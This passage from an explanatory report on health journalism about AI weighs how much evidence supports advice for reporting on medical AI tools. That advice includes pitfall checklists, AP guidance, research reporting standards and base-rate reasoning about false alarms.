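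Roberts's question about how people managed before AI addresses this well. Reporters should also ask the eight questions about negative findings. Asking them would have exposed the weakness of the claim that ChatGPT Health under-triages half of emergencies. Exaggerated praise can produce distrust as well as overtrust. ICT&Health argues that sensational comparisons with doctors cause needless anxiety and scepticism among medical staff, though it offers no measurements.

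### Tested advice and judgement

Very little of this advice has direct evidence behind it. The trials of press releases and caveats were about health news in general, and the smartwatch experiments were about product labels. Kapoor and Narayanan's list of eighteen pitfalls, the Associated Press's guidance and Roberts's test are expert judgements. *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for journalism teachers, reprints the eighteen pitfalls, which shows that teachers find them useful, but there is no direct evidence that they improve stories.

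The evidence for the research standards is somewhat better. Liu and colleagues report that the original CONSORT checklist substantially improved papers on randomised trials. This benefit won't necessarily reach newspapers, since a reporter may never read the paper.

Other advice is based on values. The Constructive Institute examined 26 Danish articles on AI in healthcare and found almost no patients in them. It recommends including more voices because AI in healthcare raises choices for all of society. That is a reasonable view of what journalism is for, but readers won't learn a tool's false alarm rate from an interview with a patient.

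The eight questions are also a matter of judgement, and no trial seems to have tested them as a set. Some of them can be justified without a trial, because arithmetic shows that a "90% accurate" tool can be wrong about 92% of the people it flags. But only an experiment with readers could show whether they would understand the better headline, remember it and act sensibly on a positive result.
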